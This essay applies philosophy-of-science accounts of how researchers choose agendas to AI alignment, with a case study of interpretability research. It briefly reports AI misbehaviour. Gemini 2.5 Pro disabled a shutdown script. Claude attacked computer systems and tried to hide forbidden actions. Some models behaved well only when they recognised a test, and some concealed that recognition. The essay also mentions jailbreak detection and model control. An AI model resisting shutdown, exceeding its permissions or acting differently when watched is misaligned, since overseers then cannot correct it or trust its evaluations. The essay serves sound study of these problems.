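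An apprenticeship like this could easily spread a mentor's agenda, but the comments don't establish that it does, because applicants may choose a mentor whose agenda they already believe in. A fair comparison would follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place with a particular mentor. If those who won a place were much more likely to be working on that mentor's agenda three years later, the mentor or the opportunities that came with the place probably caused the difference.

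Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, denies having much power to choose agendas for his researchers, and Arb quotes him saying that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". He can still decide which teams get people and computing power. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them, so a researcher's freedom to choose within such a team may matter less than the team's size.

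The field also has its own places to publish and build a reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about AI's threat to human survival built an intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) identifies four ways ideas develop and spread in this community: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Prizes and papers bring credit, forecasts shape beliefs about how AI will develop, and advisers and forums can encourage deference.

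In a summary for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), Ahmed adds that this culture fuses members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge. The influences on a researcher may therefore not be independent. A newcomer might learn from the same forum that AI is likely to be dangerous, that preventing the danger is an urgent duty, and which people have the best ideas about it. An investigator could count these as three separate influences (a belief, a value and a case of deference), though all three came from that forum.

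### Refine's attempt to find people with different ideas

In 2022 Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, ran a three-month programme called Refine. He wanted more researchers like Vanessa Kosoy and Steven Byrnes, who had developed their own agendas instead of joining someone else's. Kosoy is working on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts. Arb estimates that Kosoy's agenda still has about three people and Byrnes's has between one and five.

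In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi offers a theory of why so few people start a new agenda. He lists beliefs that discourage newcomers, such as the idea that they must first master a lot of mathematics or machine learning. He also thought newcomers struggled to get feedback. Even established researchers received little on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. They usually asked other researchers instead, but newcomers seldom knew any. If he was right, people had a practical reason to stay close to an existing agenda, because someone could then comment on their work.

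Refine looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual for the field, and paid five of them to develop ideas. By Shimi's own measure, the programme succeeded with none of them. By the end, two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had turned to building up the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before starting.

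Shimi blamed the recruiting first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and by the closely related rationalist community. The applicants were alike in many ways as a result, and he thought there had been no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he could have selected more carefully for independence, and that participants should have spent more time finding holes in existing accounts of the alignment problem.

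Refine's result is weaker evidence than "none out of five" suggests. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would still fail about a third of the time. Even if each had a 45% chance, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Three months is also a short time to start a new line of research. The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all of them said they would strongly recommend the programme.

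The recruiting problem matters more for Solomon's account than the score. Refine could have tested whether different training and experience lead to different agendas if its participants had been different enough. But they came from the same few communities, so Solomon would predict that their ideas would be similar, although people who hope to impress the same forum might also write similar things.

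### Sorting the findings

Research on emergent misalignment may be an example of a salient result influencing what researchers work on. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow harmful task could make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Arb calls this a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of exciting work, and lists 17 outputs for 2025. The finding was vivid and surprising, which may be why researchers took it up. It was also new, so the next paper on it could win a lot of attention.

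Beliefs about how AI will develop are easier to find, because many agendas openly depend on them. Arb describes iterative alignment as assuming that language models are not very dangerous now, might become generally intelligent, and will improve fairly smoothly. Control, by contrast, starts from the worry that early powerful systems may already be working against the people in charge. Someone sure of the first view has little reason to work on control. But people can also adopt an agenda's assumptions after joining a team that holds them.

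| Finding | Influence on Solomon's list | How credit could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Many papers followed the first result on emergent misalignment | Salience | A new topic offered quick recognition |
| Agendas assume different things about future AI | Beliefs about how AI will develop | Researchers adopt the assumptions of whoever hires them |
| Some leaders read prominent people's memos before a survey | Deference to authority | Agreeing with prominent people may help a career |
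| Newcomers rely on established researchers for feedback | Peer pressure | Newcomers write what will earn them a reputation |
| A few donors and evaluators control much of the grant money | Funding practices | Researchers choose agendas that can win grants |
| Refine's recruits came from similar communities and had similar ideas | Shared training and experience | They wrote for the same audience |

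The beliefs in the second row don't all belong in the same one of Solomon's two classes. An expectation that models will try to deceive people is an empirical influence if it comes from experiments in which an agenda's predictions succeeded, and a non-empirical one if it comes from admiration for the person who first predicted such deception. Funding is also hard to classify, because it is part of credit by definition but also pays for computers and salaries. A researcher who moves to a well-funded agenda may just be going where she can afford to do the work she already preferred.

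### What the four tests can answer so far

The first question is whether researchers on less popular agendas believe in them. They plausibly do, since the agendas rest on different assumptions and it is hard to imagine anyone spending years on Kosoy's mathematics without thinking it important. But the surveys covered people at a single time and didn't follow them from before they chose an agenda, so they can't show whether belief came first.

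The question also needs different wording in alignment. Rival theories of continental drift could not all be true, but evaluations and control could both succeed, and a company could use both. Asking researchers which agenda is "right" would therefore produce confusing answers, and it would be better to ask which agenda should get the next ten researchers. Even that question could be misread. In the survey of AI safety leaders, some respondents thought a question about extra resources was about dividing a fixed total, so that supporting one area meant taking resources from another.

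The evidence on background is a little better but still indirect. Refine failed to recruit people with different backgrounds, so it couldn't show which agendas they would have chosen. AE Studio's data could be used to check whether personality correlates with opinion. Neither would separate the effect of a researcher's training from that of the job prospects that came with it.

One researcher has described how crowding affected his own choice of work. Shimi decided not to run Refine again partly because MATS and other programmes were already training new researchers well. He thought he was worse at this than most people who did it, and that his other project, on how to tackle a problem like alignment at all, was far more neglected. He left a crowded activity for a less crowded one, as Kitcher's model predicts, but he did so because he thought he would be more useful there, and he said nothing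 about wanting recognition.

OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in May 2024 might be the unrelated event needed for a proper test of crowding. The team had worked on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and it closed after its two leaders left. If researchers elsewhere then moved towards that problem, they may have seen an opening. The event is imperfect because the closure could also have made the problem look harder to fund.

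*A genealogy of AI safety* has some evidence on whether effort follows rewards, though the answer differs by agenda. Organisations devoted to evaluations appeared in 2022 and 2023, but the paper found no itemised grants for evaluations before 2024, so people seem to have started that agenda before most of the money came. With control, Redwood's grants came before the number of papers rose. Papers on interpretability increased from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but this may reflect the growth of the field rather than a rush into a fashionable agenda, since safety papers as a whole increased slightly faster, from 351 to 3,813.

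The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could provide a cleaner test. Its charitable fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in the first eight months of 2022, then disappeared that November for reasons unrelated to the merits of any agenda. An investigator could compare people who lost FTX money with similar people who had other funders. If those who lost it mostly found new grants for the same work, belief in the work is a good explanation for their choice of agenda. If they mostly switched to whatever the remaining funders preferred, rewards or necessity would explain more.

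### The wish to prevent harm

Many alignment researchers would recognise Shimi's explanation of his choice. They may choose an agenda because they think it is their best way to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the idea that a project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find the idea simple and appealing, though in tension with how some researchers and organisations talk. A researcher's motive can differ from the project's aim, since someone can work on a project that aims to prevent harm because the job pays well.

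If researchers who want to prevent harm all ask which agenda is most likely to do so, and agree on the answer, they will all choose the same agenda, which is Kitcher's original problem. If they instead ask where one more person would help most, they have a reason to spread out.

In the earlier example of ten researchers, the credit seekers stopped at 7 to 3, one move short of the best split. A researcher who cared only about solving the problem would make that last move, because it raises the field's chance of success even though it doesn't raise her own chance of credit.

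The difference is larger when everyone underrates theory B and credit seekers all stay on A. Someone who wants the problem solved would expect moving to B to raise B's chance by 0.033 and lower A's by only 0.009. A second person would move for the same reason, but a third would not. With eight people on A and two on B, the field's real chance of success is 0.68, compared with 0.50 if everyone had stayed on A.

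These researchers have to know roughly how many people work on each theory and be willing to spend years on the one they think less likely to succeed. Shimi's choice suggests that some people think this way, but it is unknown whether many do. A shared commitment to preventing harm wouldn't help if they all took their estimates from the same few people and those estimates put theory B's chance of success near zero.

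Solomon could list the wish to prevent harm as a non-empirical influence, since it doesn't come from any agenda's success. But if nearly everyone in the field has this wish, it favours every agenda equally and can't explain why one person chose control and another chose theory. Their different beliefs about how AI will develop would have to explain that. Her account can therefore include the motive with little change, and the influences on those beliefs are still the more interesting entries on her list.

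The motive of preventing harm is a more serious alternative to the credit explanation. If alignment researchers already want what Kitcher's wise director wants, they may not need credit to motivate them. A defender of the credit explanation could reply that a community of effective altruists gives its highest praise to people who seem to be preventing harm, so someone who wanted praise would talk the way Shimi does.

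Evidence of crowding can't show whether researchers choose agendas to prevent harm or to gain credit, because either motive would lead them to avoid crowded agendas. An investigator would need cases where doing more good brings less recognition. For example, the investigator could ask half of a group of researchers whether they would take on a project to publish under their own names, and ask the other half about the same project as confidential work inside a company. If the second half were almost as willing, the wish to prevent harm would look genuine. If they were much less willing, credit would look more important, although some might decline because they reasonably think confidential work helps fewer people.

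### When AI systems do the research

Several agendas on Arb's list rely on AI systems to do part of the alignment work. If these systems also begin to choose which ideas to pursue, the sources of diversity Solomon describes may weaken. Geologists disagreed partly because they had different teachers and worked with different rocks. Copies of one model have the same training, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

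Arb's list includes two papers on this similarity. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, is about how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues worry that a model will be worse at supervising another model that thinks like it. Proposing a research agenda differs from answering open-ended questions, so a direct test would have many models suggest alignment projects and compare how varied their suggestions are with how varied human researchers' suggestions are.

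If the models' preferences are alike, adding copies won't add much diversity. By the earlier formula for linked influences, ten thousand copies whose preferences have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to barely more than one independent researcher. Ten thousand human researchers would come close to that level of similarity only if they had all had the same teacher.

A less popular agenda could benefit from the work AI systems add. For example, 100 researchers might be split 60 to 40 between agendas A and B, then joined by AI systems that do as much work as 900 more. If 90% of the AI work went to A, B's share of the total would fall from 40% to 13%, but the amount of work on B would more than triple. In Kitcher's model, an agenda's chance of success depends on the amount of work, so B would be more likely to succeed. The gain would be smaller if the systems working on B all made the same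 mistakes. An agenda that no AI system proposes would gain nothing, and could lose its human researchers if funders came to rely on the systems' advice.

Credit alone wouldn't correct this. A copy has no career to advance by moving to a less crowded agenda, so crowding could affect its choice only through its training or the people who run it. Those people can tell some copies to start from a different assumption, which is easier than redirecting a human profession. They would then have to check that the copies had produced different research and not just described the same project in different words.

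## A worked case: how interpretability researchers changed direction

Interpretability researchers have explained their choice of agenda in public more fully than most people in alignment. They have had to decide how far to pursue a complete understanding of neural networks, especially with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and how far to settle for a partial understanding that helps with a particular safety problem. The case runs from October 2023 to December 2026 and involves teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-up Goodfire.

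### Two ways to study a network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of simulated neurons. Anyone who has the model can read the numbers, but they aren't labelled. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer a model hope to break it into parts, work out what each part computes, and explain how the parts produce the model's behaviour.

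An early obstacle was that single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, then to rebuild the activation from that description. If each feature stood for one concept, a researcher could see what the model was representing without knowing in advance what to look for.

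Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem, such as whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers find a measurable task on today's models that resembles the problem and try the simplest methods first. One is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. Another is a steering vector, often the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, which researchers add to or subtract from the model's activations to change its behaviour. A third is reading what the model writes while it reasons.

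### From enthusiasm to a failed test

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* described a sparse autoencoder that split the 512 neurons of a tiny language model into several thousand features, many of them easy to interpret. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science.

The team spent much of 2024 on this, measuring progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations using only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

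The team then tried using the autoencoders for a practical task. In a 2025 post of negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described training detectors for harmful requests, including requests that used "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They tested the detectors on new data with different jailbreaks. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on the new data, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

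The opposite happened. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 fit them but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used activations rebuilt by the autoencoders, which suggests that the autoencoders were discarding information the detectors needed.

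The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in them. It kept them as a tool and did not tell others to stop working on them. Smith and colleagues said their own result would not have been enough to change the team's direction, and they also cited negative results from other researchers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders at several tasks that had looked promising. But Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both that paper and DeepMind's test, so the two results are less independent than results from separate laboratories would be.

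Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the test showed. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that worked better on new data. He saw the result as evidence more against using interpretability for this job at all than against sparse autoencoders. Someone on the DeepMind side, apparently Nanda, replied and agreed that the test was only one factor in the decision, but called it the "more emotionally salient" one.

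### Giving up the larger aim

The 2025 decision was about a method, but in December of that year the Google DeepMind team also gave up its goal of complete reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It was disappointed by the progress so far, including its own. It also thought that models now showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested, and that most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and complicated tasks. The team still regarded reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and wanted some of the field to continue with it.

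Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that asking how work will pay off steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. DeepMind had already agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thought too many were doing so because they enjoyed it.

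Four days later, OpenAI's Leo Gao defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao expects future AI to be very different from today's models. Gao thinks that if people understand why a method works, it is more likely to keep working, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails. One commenter doubted that any human could fully understand something as detailed as a large model, but still wanted people to do most of the work Gao described. Another was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying different approaches.

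Anthropic's team changed course too. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. These reasons concern what safety work now needs, rather than the disappointing results that DeepMind's account emphasises.

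Others kept the aim but stopped using autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known tangled neurons. Cammarata instead blames ordinary design faults and weak tools, and proposes studying the neurons directly.

### What each approach has achieved

Gao's best evidence is a simpler explanation of how a model does a task. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen components called attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. Each head had 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team had trained new, small models to be easy to understand, and nobody yet knew whether the method would work on existing models.

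Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were interpretable, but that 99% to 100% were after later improvements in design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives it some practical support. Single neurons in language models were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

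The pragmatic side's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for the concept of being tested, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector could have caused the misbehaviour directly, rather than by suppressing the model's recognition of the test, but DeepMind thinks this is unlikely.

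DeepMind's own example did not require access to the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Both sides can claim some of the same results. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found features that mark whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and changing these features can make the model invent answers or say that it doesn't know. A supporter of reverse-engineering can count this as progress towards a complete account, while DeepMind counts it as a useful product of incomplete understanding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues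 (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. This method helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training again rewards accurate rebuilding, a measure from which DeepMind had learned little, but the team also tested whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that had the descriptions did better than the alternatives.

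Pragmatic interpretability has an advantage in any such list of successes, because its supporters may use whatever works. DeepMind's definition covers any use of a model's internals and any attempt to explain its behaviour. But Marks would not count a linear probe used only as a classifier as interpretability. An investigator who agreed with Marks would credit the pragmatic side with one fewer success.

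Some successes also count for less than they once did, as Cope's fossil horses do. Autoencoders helped researchers find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, but searching the training data by meaning later proved a strong alternative. If Cammarata is right about superposition, part of the original evidence for needing autoencoders will also count for less.

### The influences and the tally

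The failed test at DeepMind is the clearest empirical influence. It was also a success for linear probes, so it counts as a single influence, in favour of the pragmatic approach. The incidents Lindsey describes are vivid too, but they are non-empirical in Solomon's sense because a model's misbehaviour isn't a success for either approach. Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive and what it will look like are also non-empirical.

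DeepMind's team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are strongly biased towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. It also thanks a senior colleague, Rohin Shah, for many long discussions and for being right about many of these points well before the team was. The team may have deferred to Shah, or Shah may simply have had good arguments.

The influence of employers is harder to establish. In a hiring notice for applied interpretability, Google DeepMind wrote that "we won't have any impact if our techniques don't get used", and described work on the safety of Google's Gemini models. The team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that looking inside models might let developers block every jailbreak systematically. In November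 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, but there is no evidence that either executive changed a researcher's mind.

| Influence | Class | Favours | Source | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising structure in early autoencoder features | Empirical | Reverse-engineering | Smith and colleagues | Inferred |
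| Gao's own results on simple circuits | Empirical | Reverse-engineering | *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Inferred |
| Cammarata's own months of studying neurons | Empirical | Reverse-engineering | Cammarata | Stated |
| DeepMind's own failed test | Empirical | Pragmatic | Exchange with Marks | Stated |
| The steering result on Sonnet 4.5 | Empirical | Pragmatic | Nanda | Stated |
| Taste for elaborate techniques | Non-empirical | Reverse-engineering | Google DeepMind | Stated |
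| Belief that future AI will be very different | Non-empirical | Reverse-engineering | *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Stated |
| Anthropic's example, since DeepMind modelled its progress reports on Anthropic's | Non-empirical | Reverse-engineering | Google DeepMind | Inferred |
| Amodei's public support | Non-empirical | Reverse-engineering | Amodei | Inferred |
| Altman's interest | Non-empirical | Reverse-engineering | The Information | Inferred |
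| Belief that powerful AI may be two to five years away | Non-empirical | Pragmatic | Google DeepMind | Stated |
| Incidents of misbehaviour | Non-empirical | Pragmatic | Lindsey | Stated |
| Preference for less explored topics | Non-empirical | Pragmatic | Google DeepMind | Stated |
| Needs of Google's products | Non-empirical | Pragmatic | Google DeepMind | Inferred, and the team denies it |
| Shah's advice | Non-empirical | Pragmatic | Google DeepMind | Inferred |

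Each entry counts as one point for the approach it favours, but several entries overlap. Gao's and Cammarata's are both cases of attachment to their own data. Anthropic's example and the two executives' support could all be cases of deference to prominent people, and the incidents and Google's products both concern what employers need. In the next table, the second row merges each of these groups, and the third row drops every inferred entry.

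| Count | Empirical: reverse-engineering | Empirical: pragmatic | Non-empirical: reverse-engineering | Non-empirical: pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries separate | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Overlapping entries merged | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stated entries only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The non-empirical totals never differ by more than one point, so the influences covered by Solomon's third condition were spread about as evenly as such a rough count can show. Her second condition is harder to check because the two sides disagree about which of them some successes belong to, but neither has a large lead in empirical influences.

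But a single total for three years doesn't show how the influences changed. Probably only four of those in the table were at work in early 2024: the early features, the taste for elaborate techniques, Anthropic's example and Shah's advice. Three of the four favoured reverse-engineering. Four entries are too few to establish much, but they are consistent with DeepMind's later view that the field had put too much into sparse autoencoders.

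The grouping of approaches also matters. "Reverse-engineering" combines rivals, as "non-nuclear inheritance" did in the genetics tally, because Cammarata's results, if they hold up, are evidence that autoencoders are unnecessary. If autoencoders had a separate column, DeepMind's failed test would count against that column alone. The test gave researchers a reason to stop refining autoencoders, but hardly any reason to abandon Gao's circuits or Cammarata's neurons.

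### The same events as a search for credit

Arb Research estimated that, at the end of 2025, 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 worked on the agenda it lists as *Reverse engineering*. At the midpoints of 45 and 150, a researcher who wanted credit would prefer the pragmatic approach unless reverse-engineering were more than three times as likely to produce a celebrated result. DeepMind similarly advises researchers that a large impact is much easier to achieve on newer topics than on sparse autoencoders, and warns that once a finding goes viral, many other people will have the same idea for a follow-up.

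Returns were also falling. After the first striking features, each new design brought a somewhat better score that nobody could interpret, and such results are unlikely to make a researcher famous. Gao says researchers should test their explanations more strictly, but "nobody wants to write papers" whose results look no more impressive than earlier ones. This observation fits the pursuit of credit better than it fits any bias in the table or the wish to prevent harm.

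The timing is harder to explain by crowding. The team took up sparse autoencoders when many others did, stayed with them through 2024, and left after its own test failed, not after a new influx of people. Credit could still be part of the explanation if the failed test also lowered the rewards the team could expect from more work on autoencoders. Publishing the failure even brought some recognition, since the forum LessWrong featured the post, partly for reporting negative results. The failure therefore favours Solomon's explanation over Kitcher's lottery, but doesn't rule out every role for credit.

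People with similar jobs drew different conclusions from the same public results, mostly in line with their own work, which is stronger evidence for Solomon. Marks, who had used autoencoder features to remove a gender cue from a classifier, thought DeepMind had chosen the wrong kind of test. Gao, who had new circuits to present, thought people were exaggerating when they said the original aim was dead. Crowding alone would not explain why Marks and Nanda disagreed about what an experiment had measured.

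Most of the remaining facts fit both explanations. Gao and Cammarata may have stayed with reverse-engineering because their results persuaded them, but they also stood to gain more credit as DeepMind and Anthropic moved away. Altman's reported interest could raise the rewards further. DeepMind's preference for neglected topics could be explained by credit-seeking, but it also fits DeepMind's stated priority of making sure advanced AI turns out well. Anthropic's researchers may have responded to the incidents because they were alarmed, because their employer needed answers, or both.

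Nearly all of this evidence comes from participants who explained their choices after making them. The people who write such posts are mostly senior or confident, and a junior researcher who moved to pragmatic work to get a job would be unlikely to publish an essay about it. Evidence from one agenda also can't establish how people choose among the others, especially in areas such as agent foundations, where researchers can't quickly test a method against a simple baseline such as a linear probe.

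Differences within DeepMind's team would be more informative than another public statement. Its members disagreed about how much weight the failed test deserved, and later about how much room to leave for curiosity. An investigator could ask each member for notes or messages from before the test, then compare their predictions with how much autoencoder research each had published. If the members who had published most on autoencoders needed the most evidence to abandon the method, pride or a stake in it would be a likely cause. If they changed their minds as quickly as everyone else, the test result probably persuaded them.

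## How to change the spread of effort, and who should do it

Solomon asks only that each scientist work on a theory that has some empirical success (*Social Empiricism*, pp. 150–151). Scientists don't have to weigh the evidence impartially or overcome their biases first. She assigns the task of correcting an imbalance in effort to funders and administrators, who can add influences in favour of a neglected theory.

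In *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, Solomon suggests grants and prizes reserved for the neglected theory, conferences and visual aids that help people change their minds, and efforts to increase the theory's ideological appeal. The last suggestion is the most surprising because it would use one bias to counter another. In 1950, for example, a supporter of research on the cytoplasm might have described the cell as a cooperative in which the nucleus was one member among many. That could have won over biologists who disliked hierarchy, but it could also have tied the research to a political movement that later went out of favour. Unlike a five-year grant, that association would have had no set end date.

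### Why Solomon calls diversity a blunt tool

Suppose a new theory has good early results but hardly anyone will work on it. Some scientists might try it because they like taking risks, others because they are young and have less invested in the old theory, and others because they want credit and would have few competitors. Solomon argues in *Norms of Epistemic Diversity* that different influences can have the same effect, so an imbalance has several possible remedies. A funder could offer fellowships to people who have just finished their doctorates, announce a prize, or look for applicants who have taken risks before.

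For the same reason, Solomon doesn't recommend policies that target one kind of diversity. Wylie (2006), in *When Difference Makes A Difference*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Solomon's article, contrasts this position with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example of community forestry in India and Nepal. Women there were the main users of forest products but had largely been shut out of decisions, and the communities gained once they found ways to use what the women knew. Because it was clear who had the missing knowledge, a general call for more variety would have been a poor substitute for including the women. Wylie presumes that targeted policies make sense only where exclusion is systematic, as it was here.

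Because the tool is blunt, Solomon can partly answer the complaint that nobody can see non-empirical influences. A funder can offer a fellowship to draw people to a theory without knowing whether conservativeness or deference is keeping them away. But it does have to know that the theory deserves more people, which means judging the theory's empirical success. Solomon's main example in 2006 shows that this judgement can go badly wrong.

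### The vibration theory of smell

In 1996 the biophysicist Luca Turin proposed that the nose detects how molecules vibrate. The atoms in a molecule vibrate as if joined by springs, at frequencies that depend on the atoms and their bonds. On Turin's theory, an electron jumps across a gap in a smell receptor when a molecule with the right vibration is there to absorb some of the electron's energy. The rival view, as Solomon described it, was that receptors recognise a molecule's shape. That view had trouble explaining why some molecules of nearly the same shape smell different, and Turin's theory offered an explanation for some of these cases.

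Solomon thought that Turin's theory had real successes and that smell researchers had dismissed it too early, largely because of conservativeness and other non-empirical influences. Wylie's summary also mentions the profession's reward systems and a clash of strong personalities. Under Solomon's conditions, the theory deserved more support than it was getting.

Barwich (2018) argues in *How to be rational about empirical success in ongoing science* that Solomon misjudged the evidence. The shape theory Solomon used in her comparison dated from the 1960s and 1970s. In 1991 Linda Buck and Richard Axel discovered the family of genes for smell receptors, and by 1999 biologists knew that each receptor responds to several kinds of molecule and each molecule to several receptors. After that, few researchers expected a simple rule linking shape to smell, so exceptions to such a rule no longer counted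 against their views. Solomon also wrote that chemists and fragrance scientists had replicated most of Turin's observations, but Barwich knows of no successful replication.

One way to test Turin's theory is to replace a molecule's hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. This changes the molecule's vibrations but leaves its shape almost the same, so if the theory is right, the smell should change. In 2004 Andreas Keller and Leslie Vosshall found that people could not tell ordinary acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical, from the deuterium version. Solomon knew of this result but took it as a sign of the establishment's hostility to Turin.

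Turin's own group later got the same negative result with trained subjects and purer samples, in *Molecular Vibration-Sensing Component in Human Olfaction* (Gane, Georganakis and colleagues, 2013). Turin then suggested that the change in acetophenone might be too small to notice, and the group made a musk with many more deuterium bonds. People could tell that musk from the ordinary one. Other researchers were unconvinced, because smell tests on people are hard to control and none of this showed what happened at a receptor.

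In 2015 Eric Block and colleagues screened 330 human receptors and found one that responded strongly to musks. It responded equally to the ordinary and deuterium versions (Vosshall 2015). Nine other receptors, tested with many pairs of molecules, didn't distinguish the versions either. In a commentary on the work, Vosshall acknowledged the usual weakness of negative results, and Turin objected that receptors in a dish may behave differently from those in a nose.

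A positive result can also mislead. In *Minute Impurities Contribute Significantly to Olfactory Receptor Ligand Studies* (2017), Paoli, Münch and colleagues, including Turin, saw fruit flies respond to a deuterium version of benzaldehyde through one receptor. They traced the whole response to ethyl acetate, an impurity that made up 0.0006% of the sample.

Doty's (2025) review, *Odors as cognitive constructs*, reports a consensus that vibration sensing at the receptor is implausible. It describes an experiment on 23,812 smell neurons in which only 0.81% responded differently to the two versions, perhaps because deuterium slightly changes how a molecule mixes with water. Mirror-image forms of carvone are another difficulty, since they vibrate identically but one smells of caraway and the other of spearmint. But Doty also finds that theories based on chemical structure have failed to predict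 smells in general, and that some researchers still want to combine the two approaches.

This outcome alone doesn't refute Solomon, because researchers can reject a false theory for bad reasons. Barwich's criticism is more damaging where it concerns facts available in 2006, such as the discovery of the receptors and the failed test of 2004. Solomon had misjudged how much empirical success each side had, and even a perfect count of biases could not have corrected this mistake.

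Her policy would still have been useful if the extra money had gone to tests. A few teams spent about ten years on experiments that made the theory much less plausible and taught the field to check its samples for tiny impurities. That was probably about the right amount of effort. A grant open to anyone who could find out whether a receptor detects vibrations would have been a better use of money than a prize for the theory's supporters.

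### Rolin and Wray's objections

Rolin and Wray agree with Solomon that biases sometimes divide research effort in useful ways. But they deny that this allows a theory of good science to leave individuals' biases unexamined. That would follow only if biases always helped, and Solomon admits that they don't.

Solomon could answer that the same bias helps in one dispute and harms in another, so no rule for individual scientists could separate the good cases from the bad. That is a good reason not to forbid pride or loyalty in general, but it doesn't excuse a scientist from explaining herself when a colleague asks.

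Rolin and Wray think she owes that explanation. They borrow the idea of a "defence commitment" from the philosopher Michael Williams. A scientist may hold a view without first proving it, but must defend or revise it when someone raises an appropriate objection. This duty also covers non-empirical reasons. A physicist who prefers a theory for its simplicity might defend that preference by saying that the theory makes predictions easier to calculate. A scientist who can't defend such a reason should ask whether another theory would account for the same successes. Members of a group can share the work of answering critics, but if nobody does it, even a field with an excellent spread of effort may split into camps that ignore one another.

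Turin's group behaved as this rule requires. When others challenged its claim about deuterium, it repeated the unfavourable test, revised the claim and designed a new experiment, which led Block's team to test the receptors. Much of what researchers learned about the theory came from these exchanges rather than from the number of people on each side.

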